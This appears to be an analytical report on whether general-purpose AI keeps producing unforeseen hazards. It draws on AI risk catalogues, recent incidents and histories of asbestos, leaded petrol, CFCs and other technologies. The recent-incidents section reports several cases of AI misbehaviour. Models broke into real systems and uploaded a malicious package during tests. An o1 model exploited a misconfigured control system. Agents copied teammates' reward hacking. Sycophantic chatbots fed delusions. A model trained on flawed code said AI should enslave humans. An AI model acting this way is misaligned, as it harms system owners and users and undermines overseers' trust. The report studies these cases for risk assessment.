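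Analysts therefore have to choose a few scenarios from a vast number, and workshop participants concluded that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk. Suppose analysts model three kinds of cyberattack and estimate the expected damage at £2 billion a year. Including the attacks they left out could only raise that figure, though it could still be too high if they overestimated the risk from the three they modelled. A lower bound is useful for comparing safeguards or finding the weak step in an attack, but it cannot show that a system is safe. Jackson and colleagues report that nobody has objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is large enough, even in cybersecurity, where the classification of attacks is fairly mature.

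The paper covers only cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and parts of loss of control. These are largely the domains on which proponents of the rival argument would concentrate. A domain can be on every threat list even though most of the ways it could produce a catastrophe have not been listed, so a short list of domains does not make the set of hazards closed either.

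One response is to search for hazards more systematically. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework that adapts the nuclear method to AI. Assessors go through a model's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the areas of life it could affect, rather than starting from popular scenarios. They trace paths forward from the model to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would enable them. This should find combinations that brainstorming would miss, but it cannot find a path that depends on chemistry nobody yet understands.

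### Accidents that no single part causes

In *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow gave a reason to expect surprises even from systems whose parts are all familiar. Some systems have "interactive complexity", meaning that failures in different parts can affect one another in ways that are very hard to foresee. If the parts are also tightly coupled, with little slack in time or capacity, the damage may spread before people understand what is going wrong. In such systems, Perrow wrote, "there is a form of accident that is inevitable", however good the safety devices. Brian Jackson applies this account to AI in the RAND paper on resilience.

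A hospital might use one AI agent to manage its electricity bill and another to order medicines. On a hot afternoon, the first agent lets a storeroom warm by a degree or two. The second concludes from the temperature alarm that the stock has spoiled and orders replacements. The supplier's agent interprets the large order as the start of a shortage and begins to ration, so agents at other hospitals order extra. Within an hour the region is short of insulin, although each agent has done roughly what its owner wanted.

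A list of component failures would not include this accident, because no component failed. Adding it afterwards would help only if the same sequence happened again. Slack works better, because a week's spare insulin, or a rule that a person must approve unusually large orders, would limit the harm even if nobody had foreseen the chain of events.

Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" because companies are adding fast and unpredictable agents to systems that were already complex. But accidents can be inevitable without being catastrophic. The plausible incidents he cites cost from millions of dollars to billions or more, and he considers even the largest far less severe than a national catastrophe. Perrow's account is good support for premise 1, that new kinds of hazard keep appearing, but much weaker support for premise 2, that enough of the catastrophic risk comes from them.

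### Listing effects instead of causes

Catastrophes may have unlimited possible causes but hurt people in only a few ways: people fall ill, lose food or electricity, come under attack, or lose control of their government. A planner could make a short list of these effects and prepare for each, whatever AI makes possible.

Liu and colleagues come close to this position. They argue that many paths lead to the same disaster, so blocking one may barely reduce the overall risk. If ten equally likely causes could each black out a country, blocking one would remove a tenth of the risk, while a stock of spare transformers might help with all ten. They want researchers to study vulnerability and exposure as well as hazards, though they still consider work on particular hazards necessary.

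Listing effects avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is guessing the next invention. Being able to list them also helps the case for general resilience more than it hurts it. If the effects were as endless as the causes, nobody could prepare for an unlisted hazard, and premise 4 would fail.

Each entry on the short list covers very different events, however. "Loss of power" could mean three days or three months, and a hospital with a week's fuel can cope only with the shorter outage. "Disease" includes both seasonal flu and a virus designed to evade vaccines. The nuclear assessments show how much uncertainty can remain after analysts have named the effect. According to the NRC, their estimates of core damage are fairly precise, but their estimates of the resulting illness and economic loss are the least certain, partly because they depend so much on the wind. A planner can make the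 entries more detailed, but then the list grows and may again leave something out.

Prevention usually requires some knowledge of the cause, as DNA screening does. The inhabitants of the magnesium planet could have listed "everything dies" as a possible effect without knowing to avoid sparks. A list of effects therefore gives little guidance on how to deal with harms that leave few survivors.

Effects can also build up without any event that a planner would recognise as an emergency. Liu and colleagues describe how unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda, none of them catastrophic alone, might together make the public so distrustful that governments could no longer cooperate on climate change or engineered diseases. A planner could add "loss of trust" to the list of hazards, but it would be unclear what to stockpile for it or when to start using the stockpile.

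## Whether AI keeps producing new kinds of hazard

If general-purpose AI kept producing new kinds of hazard, catalogues of its risks would keep needing new categories, and incidents would keep surprising even well-read experts. The first is easy to check because one research team has spent two years collecting the catalogues. The second takes more judgement, because someone has to look for an earlier warning of each incident and decide whether it was specific enough to count.

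### A catalogue of other people's lists

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of AI risks identified by others. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched more than 17,000 records for documents that classify the risks of AI in general. They copied each risk in its original wording and sorted the risks by the harm described. Their classification has seven domains, such as misinformation, which are divided into subdomains, such as fraud and scams. The team has released four versions, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) and earlier *Repository Updates* (2024) give their dates and sizes.

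| Version | Frameworks | Entries | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | about 777 | 23 |
| December 2024 | 56 | over 1,000 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 65 | over 1,600 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

The number of entries more than doubled, mostly because more people wrote lists. Each entry is one item on one list, and the lists overlap heavily. For example, more than half of the documents mention unfair discrimination, and more than half mention leaks of private information.

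The number of subdomains, which is a better sign of new kinds of hazard, rose by one with the addition of multi-agent risks, the harms that can arise when AI systems interact. Slattery and colleagues give the example of driving models that had learned either American or Indian customs for making way for emergency vehicles. When models with different customs shared the road, they blocked it in 77.5 per cent of scenarios, although all of them were trying to clear it.

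The categories changed little after the first 200 entries. The team started from a 2022 taxonomy of 20 language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. After the first 100 entries, the team had to add a domain for AI systems that malfunction or pursue their own goals, as well as subdomains for competition between developers and failures of governance. After the next 100, it added the welfare of AI systems. The remaining 577 entries in the first version led to only one more subdomain, split from an existing one. The 948 entries after that led to only one addition, multi-agent risks.

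This slowdown could mean that the list already included nearly all the broad kinds of hazard. It could also mean that the people sorting the entries had grown used to their own categories. From the second version on, one person extracted and sorted the new entries, and only the unclear ones went to the rest of the team.

The individual lists are much less complete than the combined one. The average framework covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most thorough covered 20. Some were narrow on purpose, such as a paper about harm to animals. Still, a company that relied on a typical framework would miss two-thirds of the subdomains, even though others had already written about all of them. Rarely mentioned subdomains are not necessarily new. Only two documents mention the welfare of AI systems, and one dates from 2016.

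### The chance that the next entry is new

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how much a collection is still missing, as part of their work on German ciphers at Bletchley Park. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is:

number of kinds that have appeared exactly once ÷ total number of observations

Suppose a collector nets 200 butterflies, and ten of the species turn up only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 10/200, or 5 per cent. This is because any of the 200 could equally well have been caught last, and in ten of those cases the last catch would have been a new species.

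Slattery and colleagues could assign 1,506 of their 1,725 entries to a subdomain. Even the rarest subdomain comes from two documents, so none appears only once, and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next entry will need a new subdomain is zero. That is hard to believe, because the team added a subdomain as recently as 2025. Dividing that one new subdomain by the 948 entries added since the first version gives a cruder estimate of about 0.1 per cent.

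Documents are a fairer unit to count than entries, because a paper about multi-agent risks supplies many entries on the same subject. AI welfare was the only subdomain that appeared in just one of the first 43 documents. The Good-Turing method would therefore have predicted about one new subdomain for every 43 further documents, or 0.7 over the next 31. The team found one, so the prediction was about right, although a single discovery is a very weak test.

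All these figures underestimate how often new hazards appear, because the existing categories are broad enough to include them. A single subdomain contains cyberattacks, weapons of every type and "mass harm". If an AI system helped somebody build a weapon based on physics that nobody yet understands, it would go into that subdomain and the count would stay at 24. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines the overreliance subdomain to cover both emotional dependence on a chatbot and misplaced trust in one during a medical emergency.

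Very narrow categories make the estimate too high. If every differently worded entry counted as its own kind, nearly all kinds would appear only once and the estimate would approach 100 per cent. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how finely one sorts the risks. For planning, it is sensible to treat two hazards as different kinds if a safeguard against one would not work against the other. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can stop some engineered viruses but no nerve agents, so by this rule the weapons subdomain contains several kinds. Slattery and colleagues did not sort the risks this way. If they had, the rate of new kinds would surely be higher than 0.1 per cent.

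Lists also contain only the hazards people have thought of. The order of the repository's entries is a poor guide to when hazards arose, because the team adds documents as it finds them. In the December 2025 version, for instance, it added a British government paper from 2023. A low rate of new subdomains may therefore mean only that people who write lists have begun to repeat each other.

Reports of actual harm would be a better sample. The same MIT group runs a tracker that uses a language model to sort about 1,600 reports from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* warns that people submit these reports voluntarily, which biases the sample. The model must also assign each incident to one existing subdomain, so a new kind of harm would get an old label. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) suggests instead scoring how relevant every category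 is to each incident. An incident with low scores in all of them would be a good candidate for a new kind of harm.

People could also do the job by hand. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 109 new records in the database from February to April 2026, compared with 108 in the previous three months. A small team could read all of them and search for an earlier description of each harm, which would give the Good-Turing method much better data than lists can.

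### Recent surprises and earlier warnings

Six developments give a rough idea of what such a search might find. A hazard counts as unforeseen only if no informed person had publicly described it before it caused harm or came to light. This test is demanding and can be too strict, because someone who looks through 1,725 entries for a match will nearly always find one that loosely fits. A warning should count for more if it named both the cause and the harm, and if a reader could have acted on it.

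AI-enabled fraud has grown even though researchers foresaw it. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues classed half of their 20 risks as already observed and half as anticipated, with fraud, scams and targeted manipulation in the anticipated half. These now account for 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. Malicious actors were behind 57 per cent of the incidents reported in 2025, compared with 35 per cent across the whole dataset.

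**Finding flaws in software.** The 2022 taxonomy also listed help with writing code for cyberattacks among its anticipated risks. A year later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, listed skill at breaking into computer systems as a dangerous capability. The thousands of flaws that Mythos Preview found in 2026, and the weaknesses that AI models found in cryptography later that year, were therefore surprising in speed and scale rather than in kind.

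**Break-ins during tests.** Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no evidence that they had tried to conceal their actions.

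In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had listed the ability to escape from confinement, but they had in mind a model that also evades detection. OpenAI's September 2024 safety report on its o1 model gave a closer warning. During a hacking exercise, the target computer failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control system that a configuration error had left open, and used it to get the answer. It never left OpenAI's test equipment, but a reader of that report could have predicted that a similar error might one day let a model into somebody else's computers. The new hazard in 2026 was that models could do real damage while treating the world as an exercise, which a monitor that watches for deliberate escape attempts might well miss.

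Reward hacking means getting a reward or passing a test without doing the task properly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Among agents that rarely cheated on their own, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

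Reward hacking was a familiar risk long before Vaid's findings. The idea that problems could spread from agent to agent was also in print by 2025, when the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems interact, published a taxonomy of multi-agent risks. The foundation's announcement, *New Report*, names miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the main ways groups of agents fail. One of the taxonomy's case studies described how falsehoods and bias can spread through networks of AI systems. A reader could have guessed from it that cheating might spread too, but could not have learned how strong the effect would be or that, as Vaid found, rejecting a teammate's cheat would give little protection.

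**Delusions.** In a 2025 article for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "AI psychosis" had surprised most observers. The term loosely describes cases in which people's delusions begin or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor link these cases to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that asked whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. The problem became widely known about two years later. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA in the 1960s, had warned in 1976 that brief use of it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", by which he mainly meant the belief that the program understood them. Strictly speaking, then,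 this hazard was foreseen. But AI developers were unlikely to look for product risks in a psychiatry journal, and most lists of AI risks had nothing more specific than overreliance.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of its answers were hostile or otherwise badly misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The researchers had not expected this result. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a security class.

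Of the six, emergent misalignment is the best candidate for a hazard that nobody had described. About half of the repository's documents mention AI systems with harmful goals, and some discuss how training can introduce such goals by accident. Narrow training on bad code was a new way of introducing them. So far the effect has been seen only in the laboratory, and developers can test for it now that they know about it.

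These six developments all attracted attention, so they are not a random sample and are probably more surprising than the average incident. But they leave out any hazard that nobody has noticed yet.

### Predicted harms that came late or stayed small

Lists can also fail by including harms that do not occur. Just over half of the repository's documents mention disinformation, surveillance or influence on a large scale, and many people expected AI to disrupt elections. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that this had not happened. There had been attempts, such as the calls a political consultant arranged in January 2024, in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Biden still won it easily as a write-in candidate. A shift of a few thousand votes would be hard to detect, so the evidence is stronger against a large effect than a small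 one.

Cyberattacks using AI were predicted but came late. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found very few of them compared with fraud in incident data up to 2025. Some attacks will be missing from the data because victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. After the break-ins of 2026, it would be unwise to treat the low count in earlier years as a sign that the prediction was wrong.

Harms to the economy, society and the environment make up 19 per cent of the repository's entries, and 77 per cent of the documents mention at least one. Yet the tracker has never recorded more than three such incidents in a year. Much of that gap must come from the way people report incidents. A scam is easy to report because it has a date and a victim, but nobody is likely to report a gradual fall in translators' pay. The incident data therefore cannot show whether these predictions were wrong.

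In at least one well-known case, forecasts of AI technology were more accurate than forecasts of its social effects. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the future of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about society mostly got even the direction wrong, which Kokotajlo has conceded. One forecaster is limited evidence, but chatbot-related delusions fit the same pattern. Many people expected chatbots to become fluent and agreeable, but few considered how months of agreement might affect a lonely user. Companies that list threats by capability are likely to miss such harms.

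The false alarms limit how much a longer list of hazards can help. Someone has to assess each extra entry and perhaps build a safeguard, and some of that work will go into harms that stay small.

### Mostly new forms of known kinds

So far, AI has mostly produced new forms of hazard and rarely new broad kinds. The repository needed only one more subdomain for 31 further documents, and all six developments would fit into its existing subdomains. The experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 described the past year similarly. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists more capable and more widely used AI agents, along with growing misuse, among the main changes, and both were already familiar concerns.

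New forms of hazard, by contrast, have been appearing every few months. They can matter as much as new kinds because many safeguards work only against a particular form. For example, training a chatbot to refuse to write scam emails does not stop it from agreeing with a user who believes he is a prophet. Premise 1 of the open-ended argument is true of at least the delusions, and probably of the contagious cheating and the emergent misalignment, if a new kind of hazard is one that needs a new safeguard. But if a new kind has to be something that nobody had described even in outline, recent experience gives the premise very little support.

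In several of these cases, someone had given a usable warning that did not reach the people who could act on it. The same gap exists in law and policy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative compared its categories with a large collection of AI governance documents and found that multi-agent risks and AI welfare were among the subdomains covered by the fewest documents. Better reading of existing warnings and faster communication would help with hazards like these, perhaps at lower cost than general resilience.

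This evidence comes from AI systems that are used mostly to hold conversations, write software and operate other programs, and whose failures people have survived and studied. It is much weaker evidence about the undiscovered recipes that worry Nielsen, because neither old warnings nor incident reports would contain any trace of them.

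## How often past technologies brought catastrophes nobody foresaw

General-purpose AI is too new for its slower harms to have appeared. Asbestos, leaded petrol and antibiotics have much longer histories, and we know when the first warnings came, when most experts accepted them and when the response followed. Such histories give a rough idea of how often a technology does serious damage that nobody foresaw.

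### What counts as foreseeing a hazard

Whether an informed person described a past hazard in time depends on who counts as informed, how early the description must come and how much detail it needs.

Expertise is the easiest of these to settle. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. She was not a doctor, but she surely counts as an expert, because she had seen the factories and a medical inspector had found under a microscope that the dust was sharp and glass-like.

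Timing is harder to judge, because the first warning often comes only after the first people are harmed, as Deane's did. For a catastrophe, the useful deadline for a warning is the start of large-scale harm, since an earlier warning could still prevent most of the damage. A stricter deadline would be when the technology comes into wide use.

A description should be detailed enough to name the cause and roughly the kind of harm. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the atomic bombs in H. G. Wells's 1914 novel burned intensely for days instead of exploding all at once. A general could not have planned much around that description. A December 1990 report to NASA was far more useful. One of its authors recalls in the National Academies' *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that it warned of problems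 with the foam on the Space Shuttle's fuel tank and with weakly bonded heat tiles. In 2003 a piece of that foam doomed the shuttle *Columbia* by breaking the edge of a wing, not the tiles. The report got part of the mechanism wrong, but an engineer who took it seriously would have worried about the right hazard.

Unintended consequences can be foreseen. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller and tells the patient not to drive. Everybody expects the drowsiness, though nobody intends it. Many disasters that people call unintended consequences were likewise expected by at least one person.

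### Ten cases

The best collection of such histories is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), in which specialists traced the first warnings about 14 hazards and what governments and companies did next. A second volume with the same title (2013) contains 20 case studies, including leaded petrol and climate change, according to IISD (2013), a sustainable-development institute.

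The table below draws on both volumes and adds some other well-known cases. "Ignored" includes warnings that led to a slow or weak response. "Misjudged" means people knew of the danger but greatly underestimated it.

| Technology and harm | Came into use | First warning | Widely recognised | Main response | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos: lung disease and cancer | 1879 | 1898 | 1930 | British dust rules 1931, ban 1999 | Ignored |
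| Fossil fuels: climate change | 1700s | 1896 as a calculation, 1965 as a danger | About 1990 | UN climate convention 1992 | Ignored |
| Leaded petrol: brain damage in children | 1923 | 1922 to officials, 1925 in public | 1970s | Phase-out from the 1970s | Ignored |
| Antibiotics: resistant bacteria | 1940s | 1945 | 1950s | EU ban on use as growth promoters 2006 | Ignored |
| Computer networks: worms | 1969 | 1982 | 1988 | First emergency response team 1988 | Ignored |
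| CFCs: loss of the ozone layer | 1930 | 1974 | 1985 | Montreal Protocol 1987 | Misjudged |
| Hydrogen bomb tests: fallout | 1952 | 1940s | 1954 | Partial test ban 1963 | Misjudged |
| DES, a synthetic hormone: cancer in patients' daughters | 1947 | None | 1971 | US withdrawal for pregnant women 1971 | Not described |
| Thalidomide: malformed limbs | 1957 | None | 1961 | Withdrawal 1961 | Not described |
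| Nuclear arsenals: nuclear winter | 1945 | None until 1982 | 1983 | None aimed at it directly | Not described |

Five of the ten were described and ignored, two were misjudged and three were not described in time.

Leaded petrol is a clear case of an ignored warning. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, told American health officials in 1922 that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked whether the makers had considered this. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist behind the additive, replied that they had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told a government conference that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. By the mid-1970s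 cars were releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in both the United States and Europe.

The other warnings in this group were less complete. Svante Arrhenius, who calculated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, thought the change would be slow and mostly welcome. President Johnson's science advisers did not present it as a danger until 1965. Alexander Fleming used his Nobel lecture in 1945 to explain how a patient who takes too little penicillin can breed resistant bacteria. He did not mention farms, which later fed antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow. The Swann Committee, a British expert group, warned about this practice in the late 1960s, but regulators did not follow up its concerns until the 1990s, according to the European Environment Agency. The computer worm is the mildest of the ten cases and was not a catastrophe by any threshold. In 1982,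 researchers at Xerox published an account of an experimental program that spread between machines and crashed them overnight. Six years later, a student's worm disabled thousands of computers.

CFCs replaced refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. They were safe because they hardly reacted with anything, but this also let them last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine, which destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this in 1974, but by the early 1980s computer models predicted only small long-term losses. In 1985 the British scientist Joe Farman and two colleagues reported severe losses over Antarctica every spring, far worse than any prediction. Farman writes in the agency's first volume that the result surprised him and his colleagues. Scientists had expected the damage to appear first high above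 the tropics, and NASA's software had been flagging very low readings from its satellite as suspect.

The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb similarly underestimated the scale of a known hazard. They knew it would produce fallout but expected a blast less than half as large as the one that occurred.

Nobody foresaw the harm from DES, a drug American doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues reported on eight young women with a rare vaginal cancer. Seven of them had been exposed to DES in the womb, compared with none of 32 similar women without the cancer. Doctors had not been looking for a drug that could cause cancer two decades later in someone who had never taken it. By 1971 thalidomide had already harmed thousands of children and had begun to undermine the common belief that the placenta protects a foetus from whatever its mother swallows.

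Unlike the other cases, nuclear winter has never happened. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from burning cities and forests could block sunlight, and a year later other scientists predicted severe cooling, though how severe it would be is still disputed. By then the superpowers had spent decades ready to fight a nuclear war, and nobody had described the famine that might have been its worst effect.

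Asbestos shows that a single hazard can belong to more than one class. Deane and her successors described scarring of the lungs but not mesothelioma, a cancer that can follow only months of exposure and appears about 40 years later on average. Researchers established the link in 1960, when they found earlier exposure to asbestos in 45 of 47 cases. A safeguard against a listed hazard sometimes also protects people from an unlisted one. Strict control of the dust to prevent scarring would have prevented many of the cancers too.

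### What frequency the record supports

On this count, three of the ten hazards were unforeseen, but the figure depends heavily on the test. If a warning has to arrive by the time the technology is in wide use, asbestos, climate change and CFCs also count as unforeseen, which makes six. Counting loosely related warnings could instead bring the number down to zero. Researchers had reported by 1938 that DES caused cancer in laboratory animals, doctors in the 1950s knew of at least one drug that harmed the foetus, and an official American study in 1975 had considered whether dust from a nuclear war would cool the planet. Nobody could have predicted from any of this what was about to happen, so three in ten seems the fairest count.

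Manion and Evan (2001), in *Lessons learned from the case studies of technological failure*, reached a lower figure with a different set of cases. They argue that experts and executives already knew enough to anticipate ten of 12 technological failures, which leaves two, or 17 per cent. Their test is looser because it counts a failure as foreseeable if people could have worked it out, even if nobody had published a warning.

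Both samples are tiny. Even if the ten cases in the table had been drawn at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. For serious harms from technology, roughly a tenth to a third is a sensible estimate, but it is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

That range bears on the second premise of the open-ended argument. If unlisted hazards made up a similar share of all risk, general resilience would have to be between two-thirds and nine-tenths as effective as hazard-specific safeguards to be the better investment, which would be hard to achieve.

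Counting cases doesn't show how much harm each hazard did. Thalidomide injured around 10,000 children, while the European Environment Agency's first volume projected that asbestos would kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the European Union over 35 years. The undescribed hazards in the table are minor by the damage done so far, but they may be the largest by the damage they could have done, because a nuclear war in 1970 might have starved more people than the other nine hazards have harmed. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on that one case and on how likely one thinks such a war was.

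### Why the count could be wrong

For *Late lessons from early warnings*, the editors asked each specialist to find an early warning. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, confirm that every case in the first volume involved a warning on which nobody took preventive action. Because the cases were selected this way, the volumes are excellent evidence that warnings get ignored but can't show how often, and a table that includes their cases will probably have too many ignored warnings in it.

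Lists of technological catastrophes include few warnings that people heeded, because no disaster followed them. In 1970 scientists worried that large fleets of supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer. The United States abandoned its project, and there were never more than 40 Concordes and supersonic Tupolevs worldwide.

Hindsight has the same effect, since a search of the archives will usually turn up somebody who came close to predicting the harm. Laboratory experiments in 1907 and 1934 had shown that chlorine helps to break down ozone under light, and somebody could call those the first warnings about CFCs. Farman found nothing to suggest that the experiments influenced anyone in the 1960s. He thinks a conventional risk assessment in 1965 would have concluded that there were no known grounds for concern and that 30 years of use had done no apparent harm.

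Undiscovered harms are also missing, and they would raise the unforeseen share. The cancer caused by DES, for example, could easily have stayed hidden, because fewer than one in 1,000 of the exposed daughters developed it. Doctors noticed the pattern because the first seven patients all came to the same Boston hospital, in an area where early experiments had made the drug popular. If those patients had gone to several hospitals, doctors might never have found the connection. Other harms may take decades to appear. If a product introduced in the 1990s caused a disease that took as long to develop as mesothelioma, people would only now be starting to fall ill.

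A count made by survivors also leaves out any technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, which Bostrom calls a black ball. The closest case on record may be a near miss with the ozone layer. Companies based their products on chlorine rather than bromine, as far as anyone knows without considering the stratosphere. Molecule for molecule, bromine destroys about 58 times as much ozone as chlorine. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Crutzen said that if industry had used bromine instead, a catastrophic ozone hole would have existed everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

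Studies of old forecasts may be a better source than studies of disasters, because the forecasters wrote before they knew the outcome. In 2009 a group of conservation scientists named 15 little-known issues that might affect wildlife. *Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a decade later five of them, including microplastic pollution, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had a small effect and three had not emerged. That is a good record for deliberately obscure topics. Forecasts of inventions have done worse. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) describes a panel's review of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, with wide differences between fields.

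Both exercises measured how many listed items came true, but not how many important things the lists left out, which is what the open-ended argument depends on. A researcher could measure these omissions by taking an old forecast, listing the harms of the 30 years after it, and checking which ones the forecasters had missed.

### False alarms

If most warnings were mistaken, ignoring them would often be reasonable. Critics of early regulation say that governments regularly act against dangers that turn out not to exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 alleged cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and Hansen and Tickner retold the study for the European Environment Agency's second volume. A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence made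 scientists at least 67 per cent confident that the risk was not real.

The four cases that passed were American measures against swine flu, saccharin and a maize disease, and the country's long reluctance to allow food irradiation. About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, such as acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Most of the others were scares that governments had never acted on, or cases where the critics had considered only part of the danger.

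Hansen and Tickner's study does not quite support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between". They show that critics of regulation often choose bad examples, but they did not start from a list of all warnings and count the mistaken ones. They also leave out scares that did damage without any regulation, like the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led many British parents to refuse the vaccine. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objected that they labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real".

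A fairer estimate comes from Alan Mazur of Syracuse University, who re-examined 31 public controversies about health and technology from 1948 to 1971. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42 per cent) mistaken. All the controversies had reached the newspapers, so less publicised warnings may have had a different record. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised institutions were right more often than those from government agents or campaign groups, and the amount of hype made no difference to whether a warning was right.

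False alarms can also do harm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, some of whom died as a result, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease began to spread. The head of the disease-control agency and a few others discussed this during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. Their concern was reasonable, but a faster system for delivering vaccines would have made it safer to wait, and would have been just as useful against the next disease.

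### Engines, electricity and computers

Electricity, engines and computers are a closer comparison for general-purpose AI than DES and thalidomide, because they have thousands of uses rather than one or two. The record suggests that people foresee the harms of such technologies fairly well but handle them rather poorly.

When many people use a technology for many purposes, somebody usually notices a danger early. People knew in the 1880s that electric wires could kill and start fires. In 1967, two years before the first link in the network that became the internet, the RAND engineer Willis Ware warned about the security of shared computers. Neither general-purpose technology in the table, fossil-fuelled engines or networked computers, is in the group of undescribed hazards. Two examples are weak evidence, though, and both concern physical or technical harm. Social effects seem harder to foresee,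 judging by chatbot-related delusions.

Narrow products are much easier to withdraw. American regulators withdrew approval of DES for pregnant women seven months after Herbst's study, and thalidomide's maker took it off the West German market within days of the first public reports. By contrast, no government could have shut off electricity after the first electrocutions, leaded petrol stayed in use for 50 to 70 years after Henderson's warning, and the world still runs largely on fossil fuels.

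CFCs fall between single-purpose and general-purpose technologies, since they were used in refrigerators, hairspray and plastic foam. Several governments restricted their use in spray cans in the late 1970s, but growing use in foam soon offset the reduction. This substitution ended only when the Montreal Protocol and its later amendments controlled the chemicals themselves instead of one use at a time. That worked because every use did harm in the same way, by releasing chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. An AI model that writes software, flatters lonely people and helps design proteins can do harm in several different ways, so no single control would block them all.

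Andrews observes that society is often trying to catch up with an innovation before it spreads widely, rather than before it is introduced. With a general-purpose technology, society has to catch up again with each new use. AI may also produce hazards of the older, narrower sort. If it speeds up the discovery of drugs and industrial chemicals, some of them could, like DES, have a single hidden effect that nobody has thought to test for.

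### Warnings that nobody acted on

In seven of the ten cases, somebody described the hazard before most of the damage occurred, and in five of those seven the main failure was in the response. The director of the European Environment Agency drew the same lesson from the first volume, where a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information.

Evidence and rules often failed to change practice promptly. American drivers kept using leaded petrol for half a century after the 1925 conference. Its makers had already kept the word "lead" out of the product's name, and Henderson had lost his contracts with the Bureau of Mines and Standard Oil, one of the companies behind the additive. Britain introduced rules on asbestos dust in 1931 but had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. Two controlled trials in the early 1950s found that DES did not prevent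 miscarriage, yet doctors prescribed it for almost 20 more years. In 1995, inspectors found that nearly half of the British slaughterhouses they checked were breaking the rules meant to keep mad cow disease out of food.

Some of the delay was easier to justify. Prevention costs money immediately, but its benefits are uncertain and may take decades to arrive. If two warnings in five are mistaken, officials are right to want evidence. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames companies protecting their profits, but also scientists who wait for very strong proof before accepting a causal link.

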